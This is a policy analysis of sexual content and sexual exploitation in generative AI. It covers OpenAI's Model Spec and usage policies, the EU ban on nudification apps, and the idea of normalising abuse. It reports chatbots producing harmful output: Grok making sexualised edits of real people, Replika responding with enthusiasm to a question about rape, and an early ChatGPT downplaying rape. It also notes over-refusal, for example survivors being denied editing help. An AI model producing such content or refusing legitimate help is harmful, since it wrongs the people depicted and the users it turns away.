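# Sexual content and sexual exploitation in generative AI: how the limits are defined, justified and enforced

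## How generative models make sexual material and who sets limits on it

Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a written request, called a prompt. Many can produce sexually explicit content, which shows or describes sexual acts or shows nudity in a sexual way. Most companies that offer these models restrict such content in some way, and since December 2026 European Union law has banned some systems outright. The people who write these restrictions are trying to prevent different harms. Some want to keep real people from appearing in sexual material without their consent. Others are concerned about children, either as subjects of the material or as viewers. Still others worry that a steady supply of generated scenes of abuse could make abuse seem normal. A rule that works well against one of these harms may do nothing about another,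 so it helps to know first how the material is made and who can stop it.

### Writing a scene

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. OpenAI (2025), the company that makes ChatGPT, describes a token as a basic unit "such as a word or piece of a word". The model uses the conversation so far to calculate a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. A love scene of five hundred words takes about seven hundred rounds.

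The probabilities come from training. The company building the model runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token in that text well. Human writing includes a good deal of romance and erotica, so a model at this stage will often continue a sex scene as readily as a recipe. The company then turns the model into an assistant by fine-tuning it (training an existing model further on new data) on example conversations, which can also teach it to decline a request or end a scene early.

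The text of a scene moves gradually from flirtation to graphic description, and no single token makes it explicit, so whoever writes a rule has to choose where to draw the line.

### Making an image, and altering one

Most image generators are diffusion models, which Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) describe in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Developers add random noise, like television static, to pictures and train a network to estimate which part is noise. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise. It splits the user's prompt into tokens and matches them to visual concepts (shapes, colours, textures) that the model has learned from billions of captioned images. It then removes the noise in small steps, each of which brings the image closer to what the prompt describes.

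Because the model learns concepts separately, it can combine them. It will produce a heron in a raincoat on request, although probably nobody has ever photographed one. The same ability lets a model produce sexual images unlike any in its training data. Checking the training images therefore can't rule out such images on its own, but it is still necessary, because one widely used collection of five billion captioned images was found to contain links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

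Editing starts from an existing photograph. The user marks an area or describes a change, and the model regenerates that part to fit both the prompt and its surroundings. The rest of the photograph, including the face, stays unchanged. Nudification uses this kind of editing to make a clothed person appear undressed. Ó Ciardha and colleagues call such partly synthetic material "deepfakes". Many face swaps rely on an older technique, the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images, a second scores how real they look, and the first is trained on those scores to improve.

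An edited photograph of a person always depicts somebody real, who has no say in the edit unless the editor asks. A wholly new image may depict nobody real, but a user can also fine-tune a model on pictures of one individual and then generate new images of that person. A limit that covered only edited photographs would miss these generated images.

### What fine-tuning and open weights change

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can refuse a request, check the output or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded a model, no central authority can restrict what they do with it. They can remove the maker's filters, and further training can undo even safeguards built into the model itself.

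Fine-tuning used to require specialist skills and a lot of computing power. Some methods still update the whole model, but lighter ones train a small add-on from a small set of images. Most uses are harmless, such as an illustrator keeping a consistent style or a furniture company generating pictures of its own chairs. But the same methods can train a model to reproduce a real person's likeness just as easily. This is a large part of why Ó Ciardha and colleagues, following the police agency Europol, treat the release of open diffusion models in 2021 and 2022 as a turning point in the misuse of image generation. A company that runs a hosted service can tighten its limits at any time, but the maker of an open-weight model has to get them right before release. After that, the only outside constraints are the law and whoever hosts or distributes the results.

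### The parties that set limits

Developers, the companies that train the models, set the first limits by choosing the training data, shaping the models' behaviour and writing the terms on which others may use them.

App builders, which OpenAI's documents call "developers", do not train their own models. They send requests to another company's model through a software connection called an API and present the answers in their own products. They can set stricter limits than the model's maker, such as barring all love scenes from a homework helper. In March 2026 OpenAI gave app builders ready-made policies for teenage users, covering graphic sexual content and romantic roleplay among other things. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) noted that the company offered them as a starting point, without any guarantee.

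Social networks and other platforms decide what people may post and share, but for a long time they dealt with sexual fakes only once they were shared. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studies non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), which means AI-made sexualised depictions of a real person produced or shared without consent. It divides the older process into four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining pictures of the target, generating the image in private, and distributing it elsewhere. Each step took the perpetrator some effort, and the gap between making and sharing the image gave others a chance to intervene. A platform with a built-in image editor can combine all four steps in one public post, which makes the platform a maker of the material as well as its host. This happened on X after the company xAI added image editing to its chatbot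 Grok in December 2025.

App stores, search engines and payment firms train no models and host little content, but they decide whether people can find a service and pay for it. A card company that stops processing a website's payments can do it more damage than a fine. In May 2025 one of the largest deepfake pornography sites shut down and blamed the loss of a "critical service provider". This pressure works fast. It is also hard to contest, because the firms applying it are not accountable to voters and can restrict legal material as well as illegal material.

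Legislators set the limits that bind everyone else. An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or CSAM began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission wrote the same day to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. It observed that app stores are often the main way users reach these apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began to apply. One day is far too short to judge a law, but the count explains why the Commission went straight to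 app stores and search engines instead of waiting for the sites to comply.

### Usage policies, model specifications and laws

OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, sets rules for the people who use the company's services. It forbids using them for sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content or the sexualisation of anyone under 18. It also forbids using someone's likeness without consent where this could confuse viewers about what is authentic. Users who break the rules may lose access, and can appeal.

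OpenAI publishes its model specification, a set of rules for how the model should behave, as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes these rules from the usage policies, which set out how people should use the products. The Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, but app builders and users can change the defaults. The October 2025 edition placed the rule against generating erotica at the "system" level, which meant that OpenAI could vary it between products or by the user's age, but app builders and users could not switch it off. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* covers the company's work to relax this restriction for adults. OpenAI's red lines, which hold in every deployment, prohibit creating CSAM.

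A specification is also partly an aspiration. OpenAI writes its specification to run up to three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that training sometimes teaches a model the wrong thing. It published a new edition on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents this edition as a reorganisation around five values. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same.

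Laws apply to people and companies whether or not they have accepted any company's terms, and courts and regulators enforce them. They tend to be narrower than company rules. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text of the EU ban, which covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has provided "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A separate clause covers CSAM.

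OpenAI's usage policy, its Spec and the law can set different limits. Neither the usage policy nor the EU measure bans an adult from requesting an explicit story about two invented adults, but under the October 2025 Spec the model was supposed to leave out the explicit part. The user would have been refused without breaking either. If someone asks for a nude picture of a neighbour and the model refuses, the model has behaved as specified, but the user has tried to do something the usage policy forbids and may lose their account. If the same person runs an open-weight model at home, OpenAI's two documents don't apply and only the law does.

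### Four questions behind the limits

Most limits on sexual material depend on one or more of four questions: who is depicted, who is viewing, what the material shows, and what it conveys about that content. To see how these questions differ, suppose an adult asks a chatbot for a love scene between two fictional hotel guests, both in their forties, who are snowed in for the night.

Under the October 2025 Spec, the model would write it without graphic detail. OpenAI included a very similar example, a "steamy" story set on a train, in which the approved answer kept the sexual tension but left out explicit detail.

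If one of the guests is a real colleague of the user, under her own name, OpenAI's ban on non-consensual intimate content becomes relevant. She has not agreed to appear in the scene, even if it is as mild as before. The EU ban covers realistic images, video, audio "or similar material", so it applies much more clearly to a lifelike nude picture of the colleague than to a paragraph about her. If instead one guest is an invented sixteen-year-old, the model should refuse to write the love scene at all, since toning it down would not fix the problem.

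OpenAI prohibits exposing minors to age-inappropriate sexual content, even when the content is a fictional scene between two adults in which nobody is harmed. OpenAI explains that its Under-18 Principles, an addition to the Model Spec, commit the model to putting teenagers' safety first even where that conflicts with other goals. If a fifteen-year-old requests a sexual scene that would be suitable for an adult, the model may therefore produce a non-sexual version or refuse. The company has difficulty applying these rules because it must first know that the user is a minor.

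If an adult user asked for sexual material with every physical detail, the October 2025 rule required the model to leave that detail out. The rule also covered depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activity, with an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content is appropriate. It allowed medical facts about intercourse.

The attitude a text takes toward its events is the hardest of the four to define. If one guest refuses the other, who keeps pressing until the first gives in, a novelist might write the scene so that the reader sees a wrong done and how it affects the person who suffered it. Another user might want the same events told as proof that refusals don't mean much. The two texts could describe almost exactly the same acts. For extremism, OpenAI wrote the distinction into the Spec, which forbade praise for violent movements and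 permitted factual or critical discussion of them. The erotica rule had no such wording, and attitude mattered only in judging whether a context was appropriate. Yet people are objecting largely to attitude when they fear that generated material will normalise sexual crime, leading readers to see it as common, acceptable or not seriously wrong.

### Timeline

- **2017:** The word "deepfake" appears online, for pornography in which software has placed one person's face on another's body.
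- **2021–2022:** Developers release open diffusion models that anyone can download and alter.
- **January 2024:** AI-made sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post reportedly draws more than 47 million views.
- **December 2025:** xAI adds image editing to Grok on X.
- **Early 2026:** The European Commission opens a formal investigation of X over sexualised images made with Grok.
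- **2 December 2026:** The EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or CSAM starts to apply.

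## How policies define sexually explicit content and sexual exploitation

Explicitness is a property of a text, picture or recording, whereas sexual exploitation is something one person does to another. Exploitation means the sexual use of a person who does not or cannot consent, and it includes abuse, coercion, trafficking, extortion and grooming (winning a child's trust to abuse the child). A love scene between two fictional adults can be very explicit without exploiting anyone, while an adult's friendly message to a child can be part of grooming even if it contains no sexual words. A rule that judges exploitation by explicitness will block the love scene and allow the message.

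OpenAI has published its Model Spec and its usage policies in dated editions, so readers can follow how the wording changed. The EU ban gives a legal definition to compare with them.

### From "not safe for work" to three tiers

OpenAI published the first Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't respond with NSFW (not safe for work) content" alongside rules on obeying the law and protecting privacy. Default behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, are in a separate list. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes OpenAI's definition of NSFW content as "content that would not be appropriate in a conversation in a professional setting". OpenAI's examples were erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity.

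This definition is based on manners, which vary between workplaces. A nurse in a sexual health clinic routinely discusses things that would be inappropriate in a meeting at an insurance firm. The definition also puts a swear word in the same category as a pornographic story, although few people object to both for the same reason. It doesn't mention the age or consent of the people depicted.

In a comment below the rule, OpenAI wrote that it was already exploring in 2024 whether it could responsibly offer sexually explicit material "in age-appropriate contexts". Sexual deepfakes of real people, however, were "out of the question", according to Windows Central's headline.

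The second edition of OpenAI's Model Spec came out on 12 February 2025. It dropped the workplace test and sorted disallowed content into prohibited, restricted and sensitive tiers. OpenAI restated its commitment to users' freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

OpenAI (2025) explained in the edition of 27 October that, to give users as much freedom as possible, "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". The model must never produce this content, whether the minor is real or fictional, and must not rework such text when a user supplies it. It may still discuss the subject in non-graphic educational contexts, including people's accounts of harm they have suffered, but should keep a factual tone.

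The restricted tier covers sensitive personal data and "information hazards", meaning detailed steps for doing something illicit or harmful. Instructions for committing a sexual offence fit that description even if they contain no explicit language. Restricted content is not allowed even for historical or educational purposes.

OpenAI puts its erotica rule in the sensitive tier, which also covers extreme gore, and makes exceptions for art, science and other suitable contexts. The rule applies to sound and pictures as well as writing, so OpenAI uses "erotica" more broadly than most people do.

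Under a further exception for both restricted and sensitive material, a user who pastes in a text can have the model translate, summarise, classify or correct it, even if the model would have refused to write it. OpenAI reasons that translating a text adds little danger when the user already has it. It also points to legitimate uses such as content moderation, where people have to sort sexual material to remove it. The model must work only from what the user supplied, without filling in missing parts or fetching a text that the user only names.

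In September 2025 OpenAI changed the levels of authority that decide who can override a rule. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it renamed the top level "Root" and raised it above "System", which had previously ranked equally. The rule on minors is at Root, so no message can override it, but OpenAI can still vary the erotica rule, which is at System.

The September update also introduced a different way of declining, which OpenAI calls safe completion. The model is meant to help as far as it safely can and be open about what it leaves out. In the approved reply to the "steamy" train story, for example, the model says it can't write explicit content and then begins the story. In the approved reply to a request for a sexual story about a school pupil and a teacher, the model refuses and instead offers a narrative about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences, with no sexual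 detail.

### Editions since October 2025

Three more editions followed. In December 2025 OpenAI added the Under-18 Principles, under which the model should refuse to take part in "sexualized or violent immersive roleplay". In August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relationship are appropriate for a model to simulate or discuss with teenagers. In its notes on these two editions, OpenAI mentions no change to the erotica rule, but in both it refers to small edits that it does not list.

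Mowshowitz judged the reorganised edition of 29 October 2026 to be similar overall to its predecessor. A large change of approach is therefore unlikely, but the wording of a particular sentence about erotica may still have changed. Mowshowitz's main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in difficult cases. This would be a serious weakness in the rules on sexual content, which rely heavily on examples.

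OpenAI merged its usage policies into one set for all its products in October 2025. A year later it announced the revisions now in force, which, among other things, clarified the protections for children and teenagers.

### The tests inside the definitions

The October 2025 rule on erotica does not define the term, so readers have to work out its meaning from two examples. OpenAI says it usually picks examples close to an important decision boundary.

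One example is the train story, and the other is a blunt question about what happens during intercourse. The approved answer to the question names the organs and describes the physical process. OpenAI marks refusing the question as "erotic content" as a violation, so the model can break this rule by being too cautious.

The examples suggest that the model should avoid combining physical detail with an intention to arouse, but that either can be acceptable without the other. The biology answer is detailed but has no erotic purpose, while the train story is meant to arouse but stays vague. The line is sensible but hard to apply halfway through a love scene, because the Spec does not specify how much detail is too much.

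The policies use "non-consensual" in two senses. In the Spec's rule on "non-consensual sexual activities," it means that someone in the scene is unwilling. In the usage policies' ban on "non-consensual intimate content," it means that a real person did not agree to be depicted. A love scene about a colleague who doesn't know about it is non-consensual only in the second sense, because the characters are willing but the colleague never agreed. A rape scene between fictional characters in a novel is non-consensual only in the first.

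Age can also mean two things, since either the person depicted or the user may be a minor. The table shows which tests appear in the NSFW definition of May 2024, the sexual-content rules of October 2025 and the current usage policies.

| Test | Model Spec, May 2024 | Model Spec, October 2025 | Usage policies, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical detail | Not in the definition | Separates a "steamy" story from an explicit one | "Graphic" sexual content is off limits for minors |
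| Purpose to arouse | Implied by the word "erotica" | Implied by the word "erotica" | Not mentioned |
| Context | Would it suit a professional conversation? | Exceptions for science, history, news, art and "other" | No list of exempt contexts |
| Medium | Not in the definition | One rule for text, audio and images | Likeness rule names photorealistic images and voices |
| Age of the person depicted | Not in the definition | Absolute ban on sexual content involving minors | Ban on sexualising anyone under 18 |
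| Age of the user | Only in a comment on possible exceptions | Separate principles for ages 13 to 17 since December 2025 | Ban on exposing minors to age-inappropriate content |
| Consent | Not in the definition | Consent of the people in the scene | Consent of the real person depicted |

The EU ban uses a different combination of tests, including whether the material looks realistic and whether the person is identifiable. The Spec's erotica rule includes neither of these. The ban is meant to protect particular people from a specific harm, whereas OpenAI was deciding what a general-purpose assistant should write.

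### What counts as exploitation

OpenAI's usage policies list prohibited conduct involving children but do not give a one-sentence definition of sexual exploitation. They forbid any use that would "cause, enable, facilitate, support, or encourage" the sexual abuse, exploitation or sexualisation of someone under 18. The list includes CSAM, "whether or not any portion is AI generated", grooming, sextortion (blackmail that usually involves a threat to publish sexual images), sexualising children, and any other behaviour that supports such abuse.

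OpenAI's page on combating child exploitation also lists "grooming of minors". The policy now in force goes further and covers "any form of conduct based child sexual abuse". A ban on conduct applies even when nothing explicit appears. For example, if a man asks a chatbot to help him sound like a thirteen-year-old so that he can befriend one, a filter for sexual language would not flag the message, but the policy plainly forbids this kind of use.

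The entry "Underaged sexual or violent roleplay" in the section on teenagers could mean roleplay by a teenage user or about a teenage character. Its position in a list about teenagers' use of the products suggests the first meaning. In either case, the Spec's absolute rule prohibits sexual roleplay with a child character, even when the user is an adult.

The policies cover adults in much less detail. The main entry is just "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". OpenAI does not list sex trafficking or the sexual extortion of adults by name. Someone who used ChatGPT for either would break more general rules, such as those against illicit activities, threats and intimidation, or exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but a reader has to piece the prohibition together from several parts of the document. It is also harder to tell how the company would treat borderline cases, because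 the general rules were not written with sex in mind.

### Helping, depicting and endorsing

A rule about sexual crime can forbid a model from helping with an offence, depicting one or endorsing one. A model helps with an offence if it gives someone the means to commit it, such as a blackmail message to send. It depicts an offence if it describes or shows one, as a court report or a crime novel does. It endorses an offence by presenting it as acceptable, deserved or admirable.

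A story can contain a grooming script that is just as usable as it would be outside fiction. A historian may need a description of an atrocity but seldom needs instructions for repeating it. These are good reasons for the Spec to apply its contextual exceptions to depictions but not to instructions.

Whether an answer informs people or helps someone cause harm depends on what the reader could do with it. A parent who asks how groomers gain a child's trust needs a description of the warning signs. OpenAI gives no example on grooming, but its rules on extremism include a similar case, in which a user requests a recruitment pamphlet. The approved reply is a refusal to write one, with an offer to explain how such pamphlets work and how to recognise someone who is being drawn in. The rejected reply contains a statement that the model doesn't share the views, followed by the pamphlet, which OpenAI's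 rules describe as "disallowed, even with a disclaimer".

Making some kinds of material harms the person depicted. Someone who makes a realistic nude picture of a classmate is using that classmate sexually, whatever they later do with the file. The usual defence of depiction, that describing a crime is different from committing it, works for a novelist because the characters are invented, but it does not work here because the classmate is real.

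OpenAI's rules cover endorsement least completely. Under the rule on minors, the model must not introduce or elaborate on sexual content involving minors, endorse or justify it, or suggest other ways to find it. The rule on adults covers only depiction. Help with a sexual offence against an adult falls under the rules on information hazards and on facilitating illicit behaviour, but no rule in the sexual-content section bars the model from approving of such an offence.

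Other parts of the Spec cover some of this content. The rule "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior" would apply to a text urging the reader to commit rape. The rule on hateful content protects groups defined by gender, among others, and allows discussion of hateful material only if the answer does not "endorse or legitimize" it. An essay arguing that women exist to be used would break that rule. But suppose a domestic story shows a husband ignoring his wife's refusals, and nobody, including the narrator, sees anything wrong. The story need not be explicit, urge the reader to do anything or insult women as a group. None of these rules clearly covers it, although it is the kind of text that worries people who think generated material can normalise abuse.

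A rule for such stories would be difficult to write because fiction often leaves the judgement to the reader. A good novel about an abusive marriage, for example, might be told entirely by the abuser. In an educational answer, the model can comment on what it quotes. OpenAI illustrates this with two answers to a request for an example of racist propaganda, both quoting the same line from the 1930s. The approved answer labels the line as propaganda and explains what is wrong with it, while the rejected one adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

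### Five hard cases

OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution, which needs rulings on individual cases to complete it. In its account of its approach, the company also acknowledges that the Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. Unpublished guidance may therefore settle some of the questions below, but the published wording leaves them open.

A teacher asks for a lesson on condoms for a class of fifteen-year-olds. The Spec's treatment of the question about intercourse shows that OpenAI wants its models to explain sex factually. The rule on minors also has an exception for sex education, so the lesson can acknowledge that some teenagers have sex if it stays factual and non-graphic. The usage policies bar content that is inappropriate for minors' age, such as "graphic" sexual content, but a contraception lesson is appropriate for fifteen-year-olds.

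A diagram of an erect penis makes a lesson on how to put on a condom much clearer, but it might count as "graphic". Neither document explains whether that word refers to anatomical accuracy or to sexual presentation. The second reading makes more sense, since the first would rule out ordinary textbooks, but a cautious model might still leave out the diagram.

**A nude in the style of a museum painting.** A user asks for an oil painting of an invented adult woman lying naked on a couch. The Spec's rule names erotica but does not mention nudity, and if the picture does count as erotica, the artistic exception could still allow it. It is less clear what qualifies for that exception, since short stories are also art, yet the story about the couple on the train did not get an explicit scene. OpenAI may regard a still nude as milder than described intercourse, or it may have a recognised artistic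 tradition in mind. The usage policies do not prohibit the picture.

If the woman is the user's neighbour, the ban on non-consensual intimate content now seems to apply. The separate rule on likeness may not, since it covers uses that "could confuse authenticity" and few people would mistake visible brushstrokes for a photograph. For the same reason, the picture may also fall outside the EU ban, which covers realistic material, even though a good painting might distress the neighbour as much as a fake photograph would.

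If a country's law requires the model to withhold more than the Spec does, OpenAI wants the model to tell the user in every affected reply what type of information is missing and why.

Suppose a woman has written a memoir chapter about being raped at thirty and wants help with the grammar. The model can correct the chapter, however graphic it is, because the sensitive tier allows this kind of work on text the user supplies. If she asks the model to draft a new passage, the request must fall under the exception for artistic and other appropriate contexts, which a memoir ought to satisfy.

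Suppose instead that the rape happened when she was twelve. The chapter now concerns a minor, and the exception for reworking a user's text does not cover the prohibited tier. The Spec allows non-graphic references to abuse in personal accounts, so the model can help with a non-graphic version. If she has described the assault in detail, the model may not edit that description, even to correct punctuation.

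OpenAI's argument for the exception, that a user who already has the text gains little from an edit, seems to apply equally to a survivor editing her memoir. The argument against extending the exception to her is that a model can't verify that a text is a memoir, and other people could use the same label for material written for sexual use. An absolute rule avoids that problem but denies some survivors help, which OpenAI doesn't discuss in the rule. The requirement of a factual tone also doesn't suit a memoir, where the writer's feelings are usually central.

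Suppose a novel includes a rape scene, and both characters are fictional adults. The Spec mentions non-consensual sex by name and permits it in artistic contexts, so the model should not refuse merely because the plot includes a rape. The Spec is much less clear about how explicit the description can be. By analogy with the train story, the model would convey what happens and how it affects the victim, without sexual detail. On a more generous reading, the artistic exception is meant for serious novels like this one. The cautious reading has the advantage that it rests on a worked example, whereas the Spec gives no example of the exception being applied to fiction.

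OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services "for" sexual violence, which most naturally means committing it or preparing to. The entry just above is more precise. It forbids the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, words that the entry on sexual violence does not use. A novelist probably doesn't break the rule by writing about a rape, since that is not using the service for rape, but an account reviewer could read the entry more broadly. The EU's rule on non-consensual intimate content doesn't apply to the scene, because no identifiable person appears in it.

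If the victim is seventeen, the model is not allowed to write the scene as sexual content, however good the novel is. It could still write about the aftermath, similar to the alternative OpenAI suggests for the story about the pupil and the teacher.

**A bikini edit of a stranger's photograph.** A man uploads a picture of a fully dressed woman he saw on a train and asks for the same picture with her in a bikini. The title of Fontana and colleagues' paper, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, is worded like a very similar request. This case has the least explicit result of the five, since people publish holiday photographs like it every day. It is also the only case, as first described, that sexualises a real person without her agreement.

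The Spec's erotica rule hardly applies here, because a woman in a bikini is not erotica. OpenAI promises a "hard line" against sexual deepfakes, but the promise appears in a comment on its future plans for adult content, and such comments are not instructions to the model. The usage policies ban non-consensual intimate content without specifying whether a swimsuit picture is intimate. Their likeness rule fits better, since the edit is photorealistic, the woman has not consented and viewers could take it for a real photograph. But that rule is about deception, so if the man labelled the picture as AI-made, he could argue that nobody would be confused, even though the woman would be just as exposed.

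An edit of this kind appears to fall outside the EU ban because an ordinary bikini covers the intimate parts. The ban would probably apply if the bikini were transparent. If the stranger is sixteen, OpenAI's ban on sexualising anyone under 18 applies whether or not the picture counts as intimate.

When a user asks for a revealing edit of an adult's photograph, the most useful thing to know is whether the person pictured agreed, but the model can't tell that from the photograph. OpenAI points out that an assistant has only the current conversation to go on and rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its output. The user may be editing a picture of a friend who asked for the edit, perhaps to see how a swimsuit would look before buying it. A company that wants to stop the harmful edits must either require proof of permission or refuse all such edits, including those people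 want of themselves.

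## What it means to normalise harmful sexual behaviour

Unlike a bikini edit of a stranger's photograph, a story about an invented husband who ignores his wife's refusals does not wrong a particular woman. People who object to the story usually fear that it will normalise what he does, so that readers come to see it as common, acceptable or not seriously wrong. A reader can hold some of these beliefs without the others. One may think that most husbands behave this way and condemn them all, while another may think it is rare but not worth making a fuss about.

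*Invisible No More*, a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), describes normalisation as the first of two stages. It makes abuse seem ordinary and expected, which makes it easier for people to judge abuse reasonable or justified, the stage the report calls legitimisation. Asking people in a survey how common they think abuse is will therefore not show whether they approve of it.

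### How it differs from related harms

Desensitisation is a weaker emotional reaction after repeated exposure. Someone who reads fifty scenes in which a hotel guest refuses sex and another guest keeps pressing until the first gives in may no longer feel uneasy by the last one. They may still think the behaviour is unacceptable, just as surgeons get used to blood without coming to approve of injuries. McGlynn and colleagues treat desensitisation as one route to normalisation, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues put the two under a single heading in their list of harms from AI-generated CSAM. The route is plausible, but measuring only emotional reactions does not show whether beliefs have changed.

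Escalation is a move to more extreme material or to offences against real people. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list it separately from normalisation, as part of a "gateway to offending". A person can escalate while still feeling ashamed and believing that the behaviour is wrong.

A chatbot can also help someone commit an offence without normalising it, for example by drafting a blackmail message but explaining why blackmail is cruel. McGlynn and colleagues call such help "chatbot-enabled" abuse and reserve "chatbot-normalising" for replies that excuse or trivialise violence.

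Normalisation is an effect on people, so a text can endorse harmful sexual behaviour without normalising it. For example, it may praise rape so crudely that every reader recoils. Normalisation can also happen without endorsement. A long run of romantic comedies in which the man succeeds by ignoring refusals may leave viewers thinking that courtship works this way, even if none of the films endorses what he does.

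Being offensive is also different from normalising harm. A crude story about two enthusiastic adults may disgust many readers without making any crime seem acceptable. A polite advice column that tells wives they owe their husbands sex may make pressuring a wife into sex seem acceptable, yet offend hardly any of its regular readers.

### Three versions of the claim

The most modest claim about normalisation is that an individual disapproves less of coercion after using a chatbot. Researchers could test this by comparing the user's beliefs before and after.

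A broader version is about what a community treats as acceptable, such as which jokes friends laugh at or what a victim expects to hear if she reports a rape. These norms can shift even when few people change their private opinions, if people start to believe that everyone else has stopped minding. McGlynn and colleagues mostly mean this version, since they describe normalisation as a structural or cultural harm. Testing it would require evidence about whole groups over time.

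On the expressive version, material wrongs people by presenting abuse as permissible, even if nobody's behaviour changes. "Normalisation" is strictly a poor word for this, since this wrong doesn't require a change in anyone, but people who defend this version are making a similar complaint. A survey that found no shift in attitudes would be evidence against the individual version but not the expressive one.

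### Normalisation in written rules

English law has long contained something close to the individual version. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, an article is obscene if it tends to "deprave and corrupt" its likely readers. McGlynn and colleagues explain that a bad influence on readers' views and thoughts is enough, even if no sexual act follows.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), a research project with a much more detailed rule, trained small language models on ordinary documents, about a tenth of which had short ethical comments inserted. Another model wrote the comments, guided by a "constitution", a list of values with notes on what respects or violates each one. Its section on sexual violence treats CSAM and the normalisation of sexual contact between adults and children as unconditional violations. For adults, the section is against content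 that "frames coercion as seduction, minimises resistance, or presents assault as deserved". It also covers stalking presented as romance, pressure of the "you owe me" kind, the use of authority to obtain sex, and rape myths, which blame victims because of their clothes, drinking or relationship with the attacker.

The constitution's test for fiction is its framing. A novel can depict an assault to show its consequences, but it violates the value if it presents the assault as titillating. A separate section on serious wrongdoing leaves out conduct whose legal status varies between countries, such as sex work. This limit is sensible, because a rule against normalising harm can easily be stretched to cover whatever its writers dislike.

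The fiction test requires a reviewer to decide whether the framing "eroticises, glamorises, or normalises the harm", but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a scene normalises assault. It is easier to judge whether a scene eroticises assault, but such a scene may not lead anyone to think assault is acceptable. Minder and colleagues found that models trained this way from the start followed the constitution better than comparison models. This shows that a model can learn such rules, but not that the rules sort novels correctly.

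Company rules rarely go so far. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) compares 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of categories developers use to sort harmful content. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, has a category for responses that "contain, describe, enable, encourage, or endorse" the sexual abuse of children. OpenAI's moderation tool defines its general sexual category as content meant to arouse, and Microsoft's Azure service defines its own by references to anatomy, romance and sexual acts. Neither definition mentions approval, and nor do the sexual-content rules in OpenAI's Model Spec where adults are concerned.

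Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, prohibits pornography, CSAM and graphic violence, but McGlynn and colleagues found no explicit policy there on rape or incest in roleplay. The rules of *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, are closer to the constitution. They forbid a model to "describe, justify, or instruct" sexual coercion but allow it to condemn abuse or report on it neutrally. Read literally, the ban on describing sexual coercion would exclude most serious novels about rape as well as texts that excuse it.

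Another approach is to judge a story by how it ends. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reproduces a sample policy for a film company, which permits scenes of financial crime if they do not glamorise it and the criminals end up arrested, tried, convicted and imprisoned. A reviewer can easily check the ending. But if sexual crime were judged by the ending alone, a truthful film about a rape that the victim never reports would be rejected, and a film that eroticises rape would be accepted if the rapist is imprisoned at the end.

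### The argument in five premises

People who want developers to restrict normalising material usually rely on an argument of this form:

1. Generative models produce material that presents sexual crime as acceptable.
2. Exposure to this material changes people's beliefs or a community's norms.
3. Those changes lead to more offending or to less help for victims.
4. Generated material adds to what existing media already do.
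5. Restricting it lowers exposure at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be about 33%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the premises are probably not independent, but the example shows that an argument can be doubtful even when each step is plausible.

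Premise 1 can hold even if a model has no attitudes, because text can express approval that its writer doesn't hold. A copywriter who despises a product can still write an advertisement that recommends it, and readers respond to the advertisement. Models have produced text of this kind. McGlynn and colleagues cite a study in which Replika, a companion chatbot, answered with enthusiasm when asked whether raping women would be exciting, and another in which an early version of ChatGPT completed a sentence about women with a passage playing down rape. These examples are old, and nine of the 16 relevant studies and reports in their review used data from 2023 or earlier, so this evidence reveals little about how often current models produce such text.

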